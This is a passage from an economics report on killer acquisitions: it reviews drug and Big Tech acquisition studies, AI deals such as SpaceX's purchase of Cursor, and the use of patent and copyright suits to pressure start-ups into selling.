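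They also report that inventors whose fields overlapped with the buyer's were more likely to stay and remain productive, the opposite of what one would expect if killer acquisitions caused much of the damage. But their regression table only partly supports this finding. Inventors with high overlap were already less likely to leave and more productive before the takeover, and the takeover raised departures by about 12 points both for them and for inventors with no overlap. Among those who stayed, patenting fell more in the high-overlap group, from a higher starting point. They also measure overlap by shared patent categories, which are much broader than the same disease and mechanism, so the result is weak evidence about killer acquisitions either way.

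The study suggests that takeovers disrupt research in general, which is why Cunningham and colleagues needed buyers with no overlapping products as their main comparison.

### The European Commission's search for suspicious deals

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how often killer acquisitions occur but could not name cases. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the European Commission, tried to identify them. It examined deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as purchases of companies. It used public trial registries and treated a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity for two years and never resumed.

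| What remained after each step | Deals |
|---|---|
| All drug industry deals found | 6,315 |
| Public information showed which drugs the deal covered | 3,193 |
| The deal brought together two drugs for the same disease with a related mechanism | 240 |
| One of the two drugs stopped afterwards | 183 |
| No evident technical or safety reason for stopping | 92 |
| Still in need of scrutiny after case-by-case reading | 89 |

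Most drugs fail anyway, so the drop from 240 to 183 is less alarming than it looks. The important number is 89, or 37 percent of the overlapping deals. Buccirossi and colleagues read only about half of the suspicious deals individually. They cleared three, mainly because the drug was still in development, and found too little evidence to confirm that any of the others was a killer acquisition. Public sources rarely showed whether two drugs would really have competed for the same patients, or what the companies had planned before the deal.

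Many of the 89 deals also gave nobody clear power to stop a project. About 37 were research agreements, whose terms on who controls the result are usually secret. Another 26 or so were licences, of which only 12 were identifiably exclusive, and a company with a non-exclusive licence can hardly keep a drug off the market. Seventeen were purchases of whole companies. The study counted a deal if either company's drug was dropped, so some of these may be reverse killer acquisitions, in which the buyer drops its own project.

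Those 17 purchases differed from the rest in ways that fit the economic theory. The drugs tended to be further along, often with one in phase 2 trials and the other either in phase 2 or already on sale, and they usually had few competitors. Buccirossi and colleagues also tried to train an algorithm to identify likely killer acquisitions from facts available when the deal was signed. On closer reading, the deals it selected were as ambiguous as those it did not, so a competition authority could not use it as a filter.

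In 19 of the 490 company purchases in their sample, or 3.8 percent, they found a suspicious discontinuation before reading the cases individually. They call this remarkably close to Cunningham and colleagues' lowest estimate of 3.4 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but the numbers measure different things. The 3.4 percent is an excess over discontinuations among drugs without an overlap, while the 3.8 percent is the share of purchases with a discontinuation that nobody could explain from public records. Some of those discontinuations would have happened without any deal.

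The study did not find deals clustering just under a US reporting threshold, but it was not a good test. It looked for clustering at $50 million, whereas the 2021 result concerns the threshold based on $200 million. It also left out companies that had never registered a trial, which would include many of the smallest targets.

The programme of the European Commission's *Online expert workshop* (2025) lists Ederer on a panel of economists discussing how common killer acquisitions are. Lawyers took quite different messages from the event about the study, which the consultancy Lear led. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025) states that 37 percent of all drug industry transactions could involve killer acquisitions. That uses the wrong denominator, because the 89 deals in question are 37 percent of the 240 with an overlap but under 3 percent of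 the 3,193 that the study could assess. *The Dark Side of the Moon*, from the law firm Freshfields, summarises the same findings as "no conclusive evidence". That is accurate about individual deals, but it could leave a reader thinking that the study found nothing.

Buccirossi and colleagues also describe earlier work for the Commission by Informa Pharma Consulting and Szücs (2020), which found that a project was more likely to stop when it overlapped with another of the buyer's projects for the same disease, and that acquisitions did not speed up development. Newer research measures the effects of drug mergers differently. According to *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025), Schutz (2023) tracks patents, research spending and drugs in trials, while Bonaimé and Wang (2024) count FDA approvals. Approvals are closer to what Economists Incorporated wanted to see,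 but counting them does not show why a company abandoned a particular project.

### What carries over to AI

The method of the drug studies applies to AI better than their numerical results do. Studies of AI acquisitions should compare start-ups bought by a direct competitor with start-ups bought by a company in another line of business, because some disruption follows almost any takeover. The drug results also suggest looking first at markets where the buyer has few rivals and at deals priced just below a reporting threshold.

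The comparison would be much harder for AI companies because no registry lists the projects they have under way, so an observer sees only the products they chose to announce. A project that a buyer stopped before launch may leave no trace, and there is no pool of unsold projects with known histories to compare with the sold ones. Even with trial registries, Buccirossi and colleagues had to exclude almost half of their deals because they couldn't tell which drugs were involved.

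AI products also have no approval stages. Drugs in the second phase of trials have all passed the same kind of test, so researchers can compare them with one another. Two AI start-ups of the same age are harder to compare, because one might have a working product and the other only a demonstration.

Two years without news is a reasonable sign that a company has abandoned a drug that takes ten years to develop. An AI product can become obsolete in under two years, so many AI products would disappear within two years of a sale whatever the buyer intended. These ordinary closures make it harder to detect a few extra closures caused by killer acquisitions.

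Overlap between a buyer's products and a start-up's is also less clear-cut in AI than in drugs. A drug can be classified by the disease it treats and how it works, but a general-purpose AI model can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions, so under a loose definition it competes with nearly every AI start-up. A strict definition would miss start-ups that could have moved into the buyer's market later.

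A closed product is weaker evidence of a killer acquisition in software than in drugs, where the patent and the molecule hold most of the value. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) gives the example of Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service that Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly shut down. Facebook announced that Drop.io's chief executive would join the company, which suggests that Facebook wanted the talent. In the drug data, 78 percent of inventors went elsewhere, which helped to rule out that explanation. Researchers could run the same check on AI deals by tracing where the start-up's engineers work a year or two later.

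There is no reason to expect the 5.3 percent estimate to hold for AI companies. It is the product of a 22.7 percent overlap rate and a 23.4 percent shortfall in development, both measured on drug projects that began before 2011, and either figure could be different for AI.

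## What happens to products after software and AI companies buy start-ups

In *Mergers in the digital economy*, Gautier and Lamesch (2021) studied the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017, whose median age was four years. They had no registry of software products to consult, so in September 2019 they checked websites and press reports for each company. They counted a product as discontinued if the buyer had announced its closure, if its website had gone or had stopped offering it, or if support or updates had ended.

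By this test, the buyers had discontinued 60 percent of the products, most of them within a year of the purchase. Another 27 percent were still running, and the status of the rest was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79 percent of the products it bought and Microsoft 50 percent, and the other three buyers fell in between.

This figure is not comparable with the 5.3 to 7.4 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for drugs, because it covers every product that no longer exists under its original name, even if the buyer still uses its code. For example, the study lists Mapsense, a mapping start-up Apple bought in 2015, as discontinued, and would do so whether Apple had deleted its code or built it into Apple Maps. Apple's high rate may also reflect its habit of selling everything under one brand.

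### What a closed product can mean

Gautier and Lamesch statistically analyzed the 151 products whose fate and age they knew, looking for clues to why buyers closed products.

Closure was about 20 percentage points more likely when the target served the buyer's core group of customers, such as business users for Microsoft. This resembles the finding that drug companies more often stop acquired projects that overlap with their own, and it would be expected if some buyers were removing rivals. But a company that already sells business software is also best placed to move a start-up's features into its own program and drop the old name. The categories are also broad. Microsoft's "business" group covers everything from cloud computing to spreadsheets, so two products in it may never have competed.

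A product bought in 2017 was almost 30 percentage points less likely to have closed by 2019 than one bought in 2015. Gautier and Lamesch suggest that buyers need time to find out whether a product will succeed. If so, some closures were ordinary failures.

An earlier draft, also called *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, reported that only one purchase in the sample could qualify as a killer acquisition. The published version instead concludes that the data can't separate killer acquisitions from purchases of technology. It still calls for closer scrutiny of these buyers, which is reasonable given the uncertainty, but the 60 percent figure does not show that the purchases did harm.

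In a later study, Bottan and Gautier traced 327 purchases that the same five companies made between 2015 and 2021, using a classification from Gautier and Maitry (2024). They distinguish products that kept their own name and website from products that became part of a larger product or service. Peer5, which made tools for streaming video to large audiences, is in the second group because Microsoft made it part of a service that supports Teams video calls.

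| Buyer | Purchases | Own name and website | Part of another product | No longer active | Buyer announced closure | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 82 | 17% | 13% | 48% | 11% | 11% |
| Amazon | 49 | 24% | 16% | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| Apple | 60 | 5% | 3% | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Meta (Facebook) | 43 | 16% | 2% | 60% | 12% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 93 | 27% | 17% | 33% | 16% | 6% |
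| All | 327 | 19% | 12% | 48% | 13% | 9% |

Bottan and Gautier then looked for suspicious cases among the closures that buyers had announced. A closure is more suspicious if it came soon after the purchase and the buyer had a similar product of its own. Of the 36 closures with enough information, 15 came in the calendar year of the purchase, and in six of those the buyer had a similar product. Another six came in the following year, and in three of those the buyer had a similar product. These nine purchases are about 3 percent of those whose outcome the study could trace, and Bottan and Gautier conclude that potentially problematic cases seem relatively rare.

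The screen has two large gaps. It covers only announced closures, while 156 other products had disappeared without any announcement that the researchers could find. It would also miss a product that the buyer waited to close. In 2020 Apple bought Fleetsmith, which helped companies manage their Apple devices. Apple closed it two years later and suggested several replacements to its customers, including a comparable service of its own. Fleetsmith overlapped more with its buyer than most of the products in the study did, but it closed too late to count among the nine. Apple may have moved Fleetsmith's technology into its own service, in which case customers lost a choice of supplier but not necessarily any features.

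These studies also do not compare purchases by competitors with purchases by unrelated buyers, the comparison that made the evidence on drug companies persuasive. They do not measure how many similar start-ups would have closed without a sale, and they leave out deals in which the buyer hires the team without buying the company, such as those at Inflection, Windsurf and Groq.

### What happens to the products that survive, and to their competitors

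Apps are easier to track because an app store lists each one with its price and the data it requests. *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (Affeldt and Kesler, 2021) matched purchases by the same five companies between 2015 and 2019 to a database of apps in Google's Play Store. The buyers discontinued half of the apps. The rest became free but requested more access to users' private data.

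Users of the surviving apps stopped paying but gave up more information, so whether they were better off depends on how much they minded sharing it. A count of closures would not capture this loss of privacy, because these apps stayed open.

Affeldt and Kesler also found that competing apps tended to innovate less after one of the five companies bought a rival. The competing apps' developers may have decided that they could not keep up with a product Google or Facebook now owned. This resembles the *kill zone*, the claim that investors and founders avoid markets near a large incumbent.

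The best-known evidence for the kill zone comes from Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, who also built the model in which customers are slow to adopt a product they expect an incumbent to buy. They found that in the three years after a large purchase by Google or Facebook, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 percent relative to the software industry as a whole.

A fall that large would matter, but the estimate depends on a handful of purchases, and big companies tend to make expensive purchases when a field is fashionable. Funding in such a field often falls back after a few years, and investors may also move on once the most promising company has been bought. Either would produce a drop even if no one feared the incumbent.

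The opposite effect is also plausible, since investors may see a large purchase as a sign that a field can produce a profitable sale. Prado and Bauer (2022) found that venture funding in the United States and Europe rose after purchases by the same five companies, though the rise faded within several quarters. Jin, Leccese and Wagman compared the five with other leading buyers of technology companies between 2010 and 2020, sorting the targets into detailed product categories. Over time, more of these buyers were active in the same categories. After one of the five bought a company in a category, the entry of new buyers did not slow down compared with similar categories.

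Jin and colleagues conclude that purchases do not shield the five companies from potential competition by other firms that buy in the same categories. This is evidence against the idea that a purchase closes off a market, but it concerns only other buyers, most of them established. A field could attract many buyers while fewer people start companies in it.

Columbia Business School's *Big App Acquisitions in Apple’s iOS Ecosystem Stifle Competition and Innovation* summarises a study by Lori Yue and co-authors, which found that when app developers bought smaller apps in Apple's app store, the combined products became stronger and discouraged newcomers. Customers may still benefit from a stronger product, so less entry does not by itself mean that the purchases were harmful.

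The studies disagree partly because they measure different things: funding, the number of buyers, how much existing apps improve, and the arrival of new ones. Acquisitions could briefly raise funding and still leave existing competitors less willing to invest. The evidence does not support a general rule that start-ups with products similar to a large incumbent's go unfunded. Cursor, an AI coding start-up, had no such trouble despite competing with several incumbents. Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* mentions reported talks about a funding round that would have valued Cursor at $50 billion. This example does not show how many other start-ups investors turned away.

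### Purchases by AI companies

Large software companies were buying AI start-ups well before the current boom. Argentesi and colleagues, cited by Gautier and Lamesch, found that Google, Amazon and Facebook bought heavily in AI and data analytics between 2008 and 2018. But the studies of what happened to the acquired products cover purchases only through 2021, before OpenAI and Anthropic began buying companies. The evidence on those two companies' purchases consists of individual cases, which can show how a closure works but not how common closures are.

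OpenAI bought Rockset in June 2024. Rockset sold a database that let companies search and analyse their data as it arrived. OpenAI said it would use the technology to help its own products retrieve information. Rockset stopped serving outside customers. Those who paid month by month had until the end of September to leave, while customers with longer contracts had to make separate arrangements.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Neptune.ai, whose software records data from AI training runs so that researchers can compare them. OpenAI planned to build the tools into its own training systems. Neptune ended its service to everyone else and gave customers about three months, until early March 2026, to export their records.

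Both products disappeared from the market within months of a purchase, so both would count as discontinued in the studies above. Neither purchase looks like a killer acquisition, because OpenAI did not sell a database or a tool for tracking training runs, so it had no sales to protect, and it wanted to use what it bought. Customers still had a lot of work to do, moving years of records or rebuilding a working system in three months. How much competition they lost depends on the alternatives, and Neptune's customers had several, including Weights & Biases and the free program MLflow.

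These closures make more sense if the buyer is seen as a customer. A company that relies heavily on a tool can gain more by having the toolmaker's engineers work only on its own problems than by collecting subscriptions from others. For a buyer of OpenAI's size, the subscription revenue of a small software company hardly justifies supporting the product, so the buyer can have reason to close it even without a rival product of its own.

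Buying Stainless gave Anthropic control of a company that supplied its rivals OpenAI and Google. Stainless makes software that generates client libraries, the packages of code that programmers install to use a company's service from their own programs. Stainless did not compete with Anthropic's models, so the purchase removed no rival to them.

Lawyers call it *foreclosure* when a company cuts its rivals off from an input or a customer they need. The harm depends on how hard the input is to replace. Stainless's generator produces ordinary source code that its customers publish under their own names, so the libraries they have already released keep working without it. OpenAI and Google also have the engineers and AI models to write the next versions themselves. A small company that used Stainless because it could not spare an engineer would find the loss harder, but it is unlikely to be a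 serious rival to Anthropic.

### SpaceX and Cursor

Foreclosure is a more serious possibility in SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, because AI companies reach customers through Cursor. Cursor is an AI coding program that let developers choose among models from several competing companies. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that this apparent neutrality was part of why developers picked it. By late April 2026, Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion, according to Capital Brief's *SpaceX exercises option to buy Cursor for USD60b*.

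SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026 by absorbing Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models. In April it announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to "work together" with it (WTOP, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). In June it chose to buy, paying in its own shares. The contract set a $4 billion termination fee if antitrust problems stopped the deal. The purchase closed on 14 August.

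SpaceX had little reason to shelve Cursor. Musk's AI business had sold little to companies before the purchase (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026), so it had few coding customers to lose to Cursor. The replacement effect described in the earlier model was therefore small. In its closing notice, Cursor (2026) said it sold because SpaceX's computing capacity would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. By July, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

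SpaceX now owns both a coding tool and a model that competes inside it, which raises the worry that it could remove rival models from the tool. Suppose 100 developers use OpenAI's models in the tool and SpaceX earns $10 a month from each. If SpaceX removed those models, it would lose the $10 from each developer who left, but it might earn an extra $5 a month from each one who switched to Grok. If 30 left, SpaceX would lose $300 a month and gain $350. If 40 left, it would lose $400 and gain $300. Removing the models would therefore be profitable only if fewer than a third of the developers left.

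As an independent company, Cursor had less to gain from such a move. It had some incentive to favour its own model, Composer, but most of its appeal lay in selling access to everyone's models. SpaceX could get part of the benefit without removing a rival's model, by making Grok the default or giving it a lower price. A developer might welcome the lower price without noticing that a rival had become harder to choose.

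On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI, a rival of SpaceX, told SpaceX that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before. OpenAI also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. The purchase allowed OpenAI to cancel, because its contract with Cursor permitted this for a limited time after a change of owner.

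OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it sells a competing coding agent called Codex and a cutoff would have made a rival's tool less attractive. The concern about contracts is plausible, because a company that owns both the tool and a competing model could use OpenAI's answers to train that model. The two motives are hard to separate from outside.

Even after the cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, adds the whole GPT-6 family and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output.

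SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build two days earlier. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX kept the agent software that made Cursor popular. Under Gautier and Lamesch's definition, a researcher would now have to record Cursor as discontinued because nobody supplies it under its original name, even though its customers can use more models than they could in August.

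The agreement removes the immediate problem, but access now depends on a contract between two competitors that have recently been in court. The August notice gave developers 11 weeks, the longest period the old contract provided for. Foreclosure would be hard to sustain as long as developers can move to another coding tool, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their own. A smaller model company without its own coding tool depends more on neutral tools.

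SpaceX also supplies its rivals with computing capacity, which is harder to replace. Stockopedia reports that SpaceX agreed to lease capacity worth roughly $26 billion a year to Anthropic and Google. Both contracts include 90-day termination clauses, so SpaceX could take the capacity back quickly if Grok and the coding tool needed it. That could leave a rival short of computing power even if SpaceX only wanted to serve its own customers.

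## How a lawsuit can make an entrant close or sell

An incumbent that sues an entrant before bidding for it may get it for less, or may not need to buy it. Nuance, a speech recognition company, offered to buy Vlingo, a start-up that was becoming a competitor, and Vlingo refused. According to press accounts retold by Michaely, Xie and Zhang (2025) in *Sue and Acquire*, Nuance then told Vlingo to sell or spend $20 million defending itself against patent suits. Vlingo refused again and Nuance sued. Vlingo spent $3 million on one case and won it, but was so short of money that it sold itself to Nuance.

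### How a suit weakens an entrant

The most obvious harm to an entrant is the legal fees. A survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association, which Michaely and colleagues cite, found that the median cost of a patent case was $2.7 million for smaller disputes and $4 million for larger ones. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even an entrant that wins usually doesn't get the money back. The incumbent also pays lawyers, but from a much larger income. Akimbo Systems, a video-on-demand start-up, shut down after its competitor ReplayTV sued it, although *A Real Options Model of Patent Litigation* lists other business problems among the causes. ROSS closed while Thomson Reuters's lawsuit against it was still undecided.

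Losing a lawsuit can cost a company far more than its legal fees, because a court may order it to stop selling a product even if the disputed technology is a small part of that product. NTP's patents covered a small part of the BlackBerry email system, but after NTP won in court and could seek a shutdown of the whole service, BlackBerry's maker paid more than $610 million to settle. The US patent office later invalidated the patents.

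Start-ups must tell prospective investors about any lawsuit. Feldman (2014), in *Patent Demands & Startup Companies*, surveyed venture capitalists and the companies they had backed, and received more than 200 responses. All the venture capitalists said that a patent demand against a company might stop them from investing, and about half called it a major deterrent, though they may act differently in practice. Investors also have to consider that they could be sued themselves. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026), plaintiffs often pursue the venture firm because a failed start-up has no money left, and they sue large, established firms more often than small ones.

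Customers have similar worries. A patent holder can sue the companies that use a product as well as the one that makes it. A Vermont technology firm cancelled two projects after a patent holder threatened its clients, and many BlackBerry users put off upgrading during the NTP case. Michaely and colleagues also cite research by Catherine Tucker on a company that held back new versions of its products during a patent suit and lost about a third of its revenue from those products.

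A company that buys an entrant usually takes on its lawsuits, so most bidders will lower their offers or withdraw. The plaintiff does not face this risk, because buying the defendant ends the case. A suit can therefore leave the plaintiff as the only bidder willing to pay much.

US litigation includes *discovery*, in which each side has to give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This takes engineers away from their work and may reveal an entrant's plans to its competitor. Judges can let only the incumbent's outside lawyers see sensitive files, but those lawyers may also advise the incumbent on a settlement.

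### How a suit changes the price

Suppose an entrant is worth 100 to its owners as an independent company, and its exit is worth 120 to the incumbent. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between 100 and 120, and splitting the gain evenly gives a price of 110.

The incumbent now threatens a suit that has a 0.3 chance of ending the entrant and would cost the entrant 15 and the incumbent 10. If the two don't agree on a sale, the entrant expects

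0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55,

and the incumbent expects

0.3 × 120 − 10 = 26.

The entrant will now accept anything above 55. The incumbent will pay no more than 120 − 26 = 94, because the lawsuit might get rid of the entrant without a purchase. Splitting the difference gives a price of 74.5, which is 35.5 less than the incumbent would have paid without the threat. If they agree before the case begins, neither pays any legal costs.

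A lawsuit can also cause a sale that would not otherwise happen. If the entrant's exit were worth only 90 to the incumbent, the two could not agree on a price without the threat of a lawsuit. With the same threat as before, the entrant would still accept 55 and the incumbent would pay up to 73, so the entrant would sell.

If the claim is weak, with only a 0.05 chance of ending the entrant, the suit would bring the incumbent an expected 0.05 × 120 = 6 and cost it 10. The entrant can work this out too and ignore the threat. In this example, a suit is worth filing only if its chance of ending the entrant is above one in twelve.

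A weak claim can still deter investors. Suppose the entrant needs another round of funding, and the suit raises its total chance of failing to 0.4, mostly because it could run out of money. Suing is then worth 38 to the incumbent, and the price falls further than it did with the stronger claim.

| Suit | Chance that it ends the entrant | Incumbent's expected gain from suing | Entrant accepts | Incumbent pays up to | Price |
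|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Fairly strong claim | 0.3 | 26 | 55 | 94 | 74.5 |
| Weak claim, investors stay | 0.05 | −4 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Weak claim, investors leave | 0.4 | 38 | 45 | 82 | 63.5 |

The example leaves out reputation. An incumbent may rationally lose money on one suit if it discourages other companies from entering. The incumbent US telephone company GTE went to court early and often against regulators' decisions on opening its local networks. *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* finds that these suits did not significantly lengthen GTE's negotiations with AT&T, which wanted to enter, but suggests that they may have discouraged entry by making it look more expensive.

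A lower price also gives people less reason to found start-ups in the hope of selling them.

### What studies of patent suits have found

Michaely and colleagues looked for the Nuance pattern, in which a company sues another and then tries to buy it, in US patent suits filed between 2000 and 2020 by companies that make products. They compared 38,100 pairs of plaintiffs and defendants with 587,863 pairs of similar companies that had no patent dispute. Within three years of a suit, the plaintiff's chance of trying to buy the defendant was 0.68 to 1.33 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 0.1 percent.

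That is a large relative increase, but such bids are still rare. The study found 287 of them, so fewer than one suit in a hundred led to one. The median defendant had 1,000 employees, so many were not start-ups. The study also doesn't track what happened to the products after a purchase, so it doesn't show how many of the deals were killer acquisitions.

A bid that follows a suit may have an innocent explanation. Competitors are more likely both to sue and to buy one another, although the result holds after adjusting for how similar the companies' products are. The plaintiff may also learn during the case that the defendant is worth buying. Michaely and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that some of the suits were strategic:

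- In 2014 the Supreme Court's *Alice* ruling made it easier to defeat patents on abstract ideas, many of them in software. Bids for sued companies then fell by 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points more among plaintiffs that relied heavily on such patents. This is larger than the average effect in the whole sample, so either those plaintiffs had used the tactic unusually often or the estimate is too high.
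- Bids were about twice as likely to follow suits in the Eastern District of Texas, a court with a reputation for favouring patent holders.
- The patents in suits that led to bids tended to have vaguer boundaries, as judged by a machine learning model that was right 65 percent of the time in testing.
- Plaintiffs that later bid won 23 percent of their cases, against 47 percent in comparable suits. Only 125 cases had a clear result, and the difference is not statistically significant.

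The *Alice* result is the most persuasive of these because the ruling changed how strong the threat of a lawsuit was without directly changing which companies were worth buying. The other patterns would also appear if companies with vague, overlapping patents sometimes found it cheaper to merge than to keep litigating.

Research on "patent trolls", companies that own patents but make no products, shows more clearly how legal threats affect small firms. US states began passing laws against bad-faith patent demands in 2013, at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them. *Patent Trolls and the Market for Acquisitions* (Dayani, 2023) found that purchases of independent companies fell by 5.4 percent after such a law, and by 8.3 percent in technology. The prices paid for technology companies rose relative to their assets, though few deals disclosed enough to calculate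 this. Sales of subsidiaries, whose parent companies could protect them, did not change. Some small companies had apparently been selling at low prices to get a larger owner's protection. *Patent trolls and startup employment* (Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi, 2019) found that the laws increased employment at high-tech start-ups by 4.4 percent, partly because the companies could raise more money.

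These studies show that legal threats can push small companies into selling, but a troll has no product to protect, so the studies are weak evidence of how often incumbents use the tactic. In *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity*, Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015) compared venture funding with patent litigation by industry and court district from 1995 to 2012, distinguishing between kinds of plaintiff. They linked suits by plaintiffs that had filed at least 20 cases, their stand-in for trolls, to $21.8 billion less venture investment over five years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $8.1 billion to $41.8 billion. Investors put in $131 billion over that period.

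For all other plaintiffs, a group that would include most incumbents, funding rose with litigation at first and fell only where litigation was very heavy. The estimated loss from the very heavy litigation was $109 million. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, paid for the study.

### When a lawsuit breaks competition law

The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, usually protects people who go to court from liability under US antitrust law. The doctrine first covered requests to the government, even those meant to harm a competitor. The Court later extended it to lawsuits, except for shams.

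The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented films on videodisc to its guests, and several film studios sued it for copyright infringement. The hotel replied that the suit was a sham meant to stifle competition. The studios lost their copyright claim, but the Court held that the suit was not a sham because they had reasonable grounds to bring it.

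Under the test, a suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". If it is, and only then, the court asks whether the plaintiff was trying to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation, whatever its outcome.

In the bargaining example, the suit with a 0.3 chance would almost certainly be protected, even if the incumbent's emails showed that it sued only to get a lower price. The weak suit that works by scaring investors is a harder case. In a separate opinion, Justice Stevens, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed that the studios should win but objected to the definition of "baseless". He thought some suits with a chance of success could still be unreasonable, and therefore shams. One example would be a suit that was worth its cost to the plaintiff only because litigation harms a competitor.

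Courts disagree about how to judge a series of suits. In a 1972 Supreme Court case, trucking companies allegedly opposed their rivals' licence applications whether or not they had grounds to. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reads that case as setting a separate rule for a series of suits. Under that rule, the court asks whether a company filed the suits as a matter of policy, without regard to their merits. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, applies the 1993 test to each suit individually. The difference could decide a start-up's case against an incumbent with hundreds of patents, since a few of the incumbent's suits would probably have some merit.

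Sham claims seldom succeed, mainly because it is hard to show that a suit was baseless. This is especially hard if the incumbent won any significant ruling along the way or raised an unsettled legal question, as many copyright claims about AI do. An entrant that proves the suit was a sham removes the incumbent's protection from antitrust liability, but it must still prove the antitrust violation itself. That second case is expensive, and an entrant running out of money will usually accept a settlement that ends both cases.

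European law is about as strict. A dominant company can break EU competition law by suing, but under the test that the EU courts applied in *ITT Promedia* (1998), the suit must be part of a plan to eliminate competition, and it must serve only to harass the other side because it can't reasonably be seen as an attempt to establish the company's rights. In most European countries, the loser also pays much of the winner's legal costs. This makes a weak suit more expensive for the incumbent, but it also increases what a start-up would owe if it lost.

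### Why the law protects most suits

Most lawsuits enforce real rights, and a rule that made it risky to sue smaller competitors would protect those that copy. A lower price after a suit is not evidence of abuse. If the entrant in the bargaining example had built its product on someone else's work, part of its value of 100 would never have been its own, and a fall in its price would be fair.

Start-ups also need enforceable rights of their own. In *What is a Patent Worth?*, Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2017) used the fact that some US patent examiners are more lenient than others and applicants can't choose theirs. Start-ups that won a first patent because they drew a lenient examiner had on average 55 percent higher employment growth and 80 percent higher sales growth five years later.

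The *Alice* ruling weakened software start-ups' own patents as well as those of the companies suing them. Lamberova and Ananyev (2024), in *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship*, found that software start-ups afterwards had more trouble raising venture money and finding buyers, but fewer left their investors with nothing and more went public. Making weak claims cheaper to defeat therefore seems to have helped some start-ups survive, while hurting others that relied on their patents to attract investors and buyers.

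### Three suits that led to a purchase or a bid

MP3.com copied thousands of CDs onto its servers so that customers could listen online to music they owned. The five major record companies sued, and four settled. Universal continued its case, and in September 2000 a judge found that MP3.com had wilfully infringed Universal's copyrights and set damages between $118 million and $250 million. That November, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Universal had settled for $53.4 million. The deal also gave MP3.com the rights to Universal's catalogue, and Universal agreed to buy warrants, which are options on MP3.com's shares, according to Pollstar's *MP3.com Settles With Universal* (2000).

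In May 2001 Universal's parent, Vivendi Universal (2001), announced that it would buy MP3.com for $5 a share, or about $372 million. The shares had last closed at $3.01, down from a high of $22.50 in the past year (InternetNews, *A Little Takeover Music Please*). The suit surely caused part of that fall, but internet shares were also crashing at the time.

There is little evidence that Universal sued in order to buy MP3.com. Vivendi took control of Universal only in December 2000, after the settlement, and said it wanted MP3.com's technology to distribute music. It kept the service running until 2003, when it sold the name to another company and the original site closed. Universal also won its copyright claim, so the suit was not a sham. Even so, the suit made MP3.com, which had challenged the record industry, cheap for one of the industry's own companies to buy.

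Record companies sued Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. One of the plaintiffs was the music division of the German media group Bertelsmann. Bertelsmann then became Napster's main source of money, investing $85 million in the hope of turning it into a paid service. Court rulings forced Napster to block copyrighted songs, and its users, who peaked at more than 13.5 million in February 2001, quickly moved to other file-sharing networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bertelsmann OKs New Napster Deal*. The suits destroyed Napster, but the record companies still faced competition from those other networks.

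Bertelsmann's offer for what was left of Napster fell from $16 million to $8 million within a month, Stereophile's *Bertelsmann Saves Napster* reported in 2002. Napster filed for bankruptcy, and the record companies' trade association and other creditors objected to the sale. They argued that Bertelsmann's $85 million was an investment rather than a loan, so it could not count towards the bid. A bankruptcy judge then blocked the sale because Napster's chief executive had conflicting loyalties, according to CBS News' *Napster Sale Blocked*. Roxio, a software company, bought the main assets free of the pending lawsuits, Pinsent Masons reported. In 2003 Universal and EMI sued both Bertelsmann and Napster's main venture capital backer for keeping the service running, which gave other investors a reason to avoid companies in the same position.

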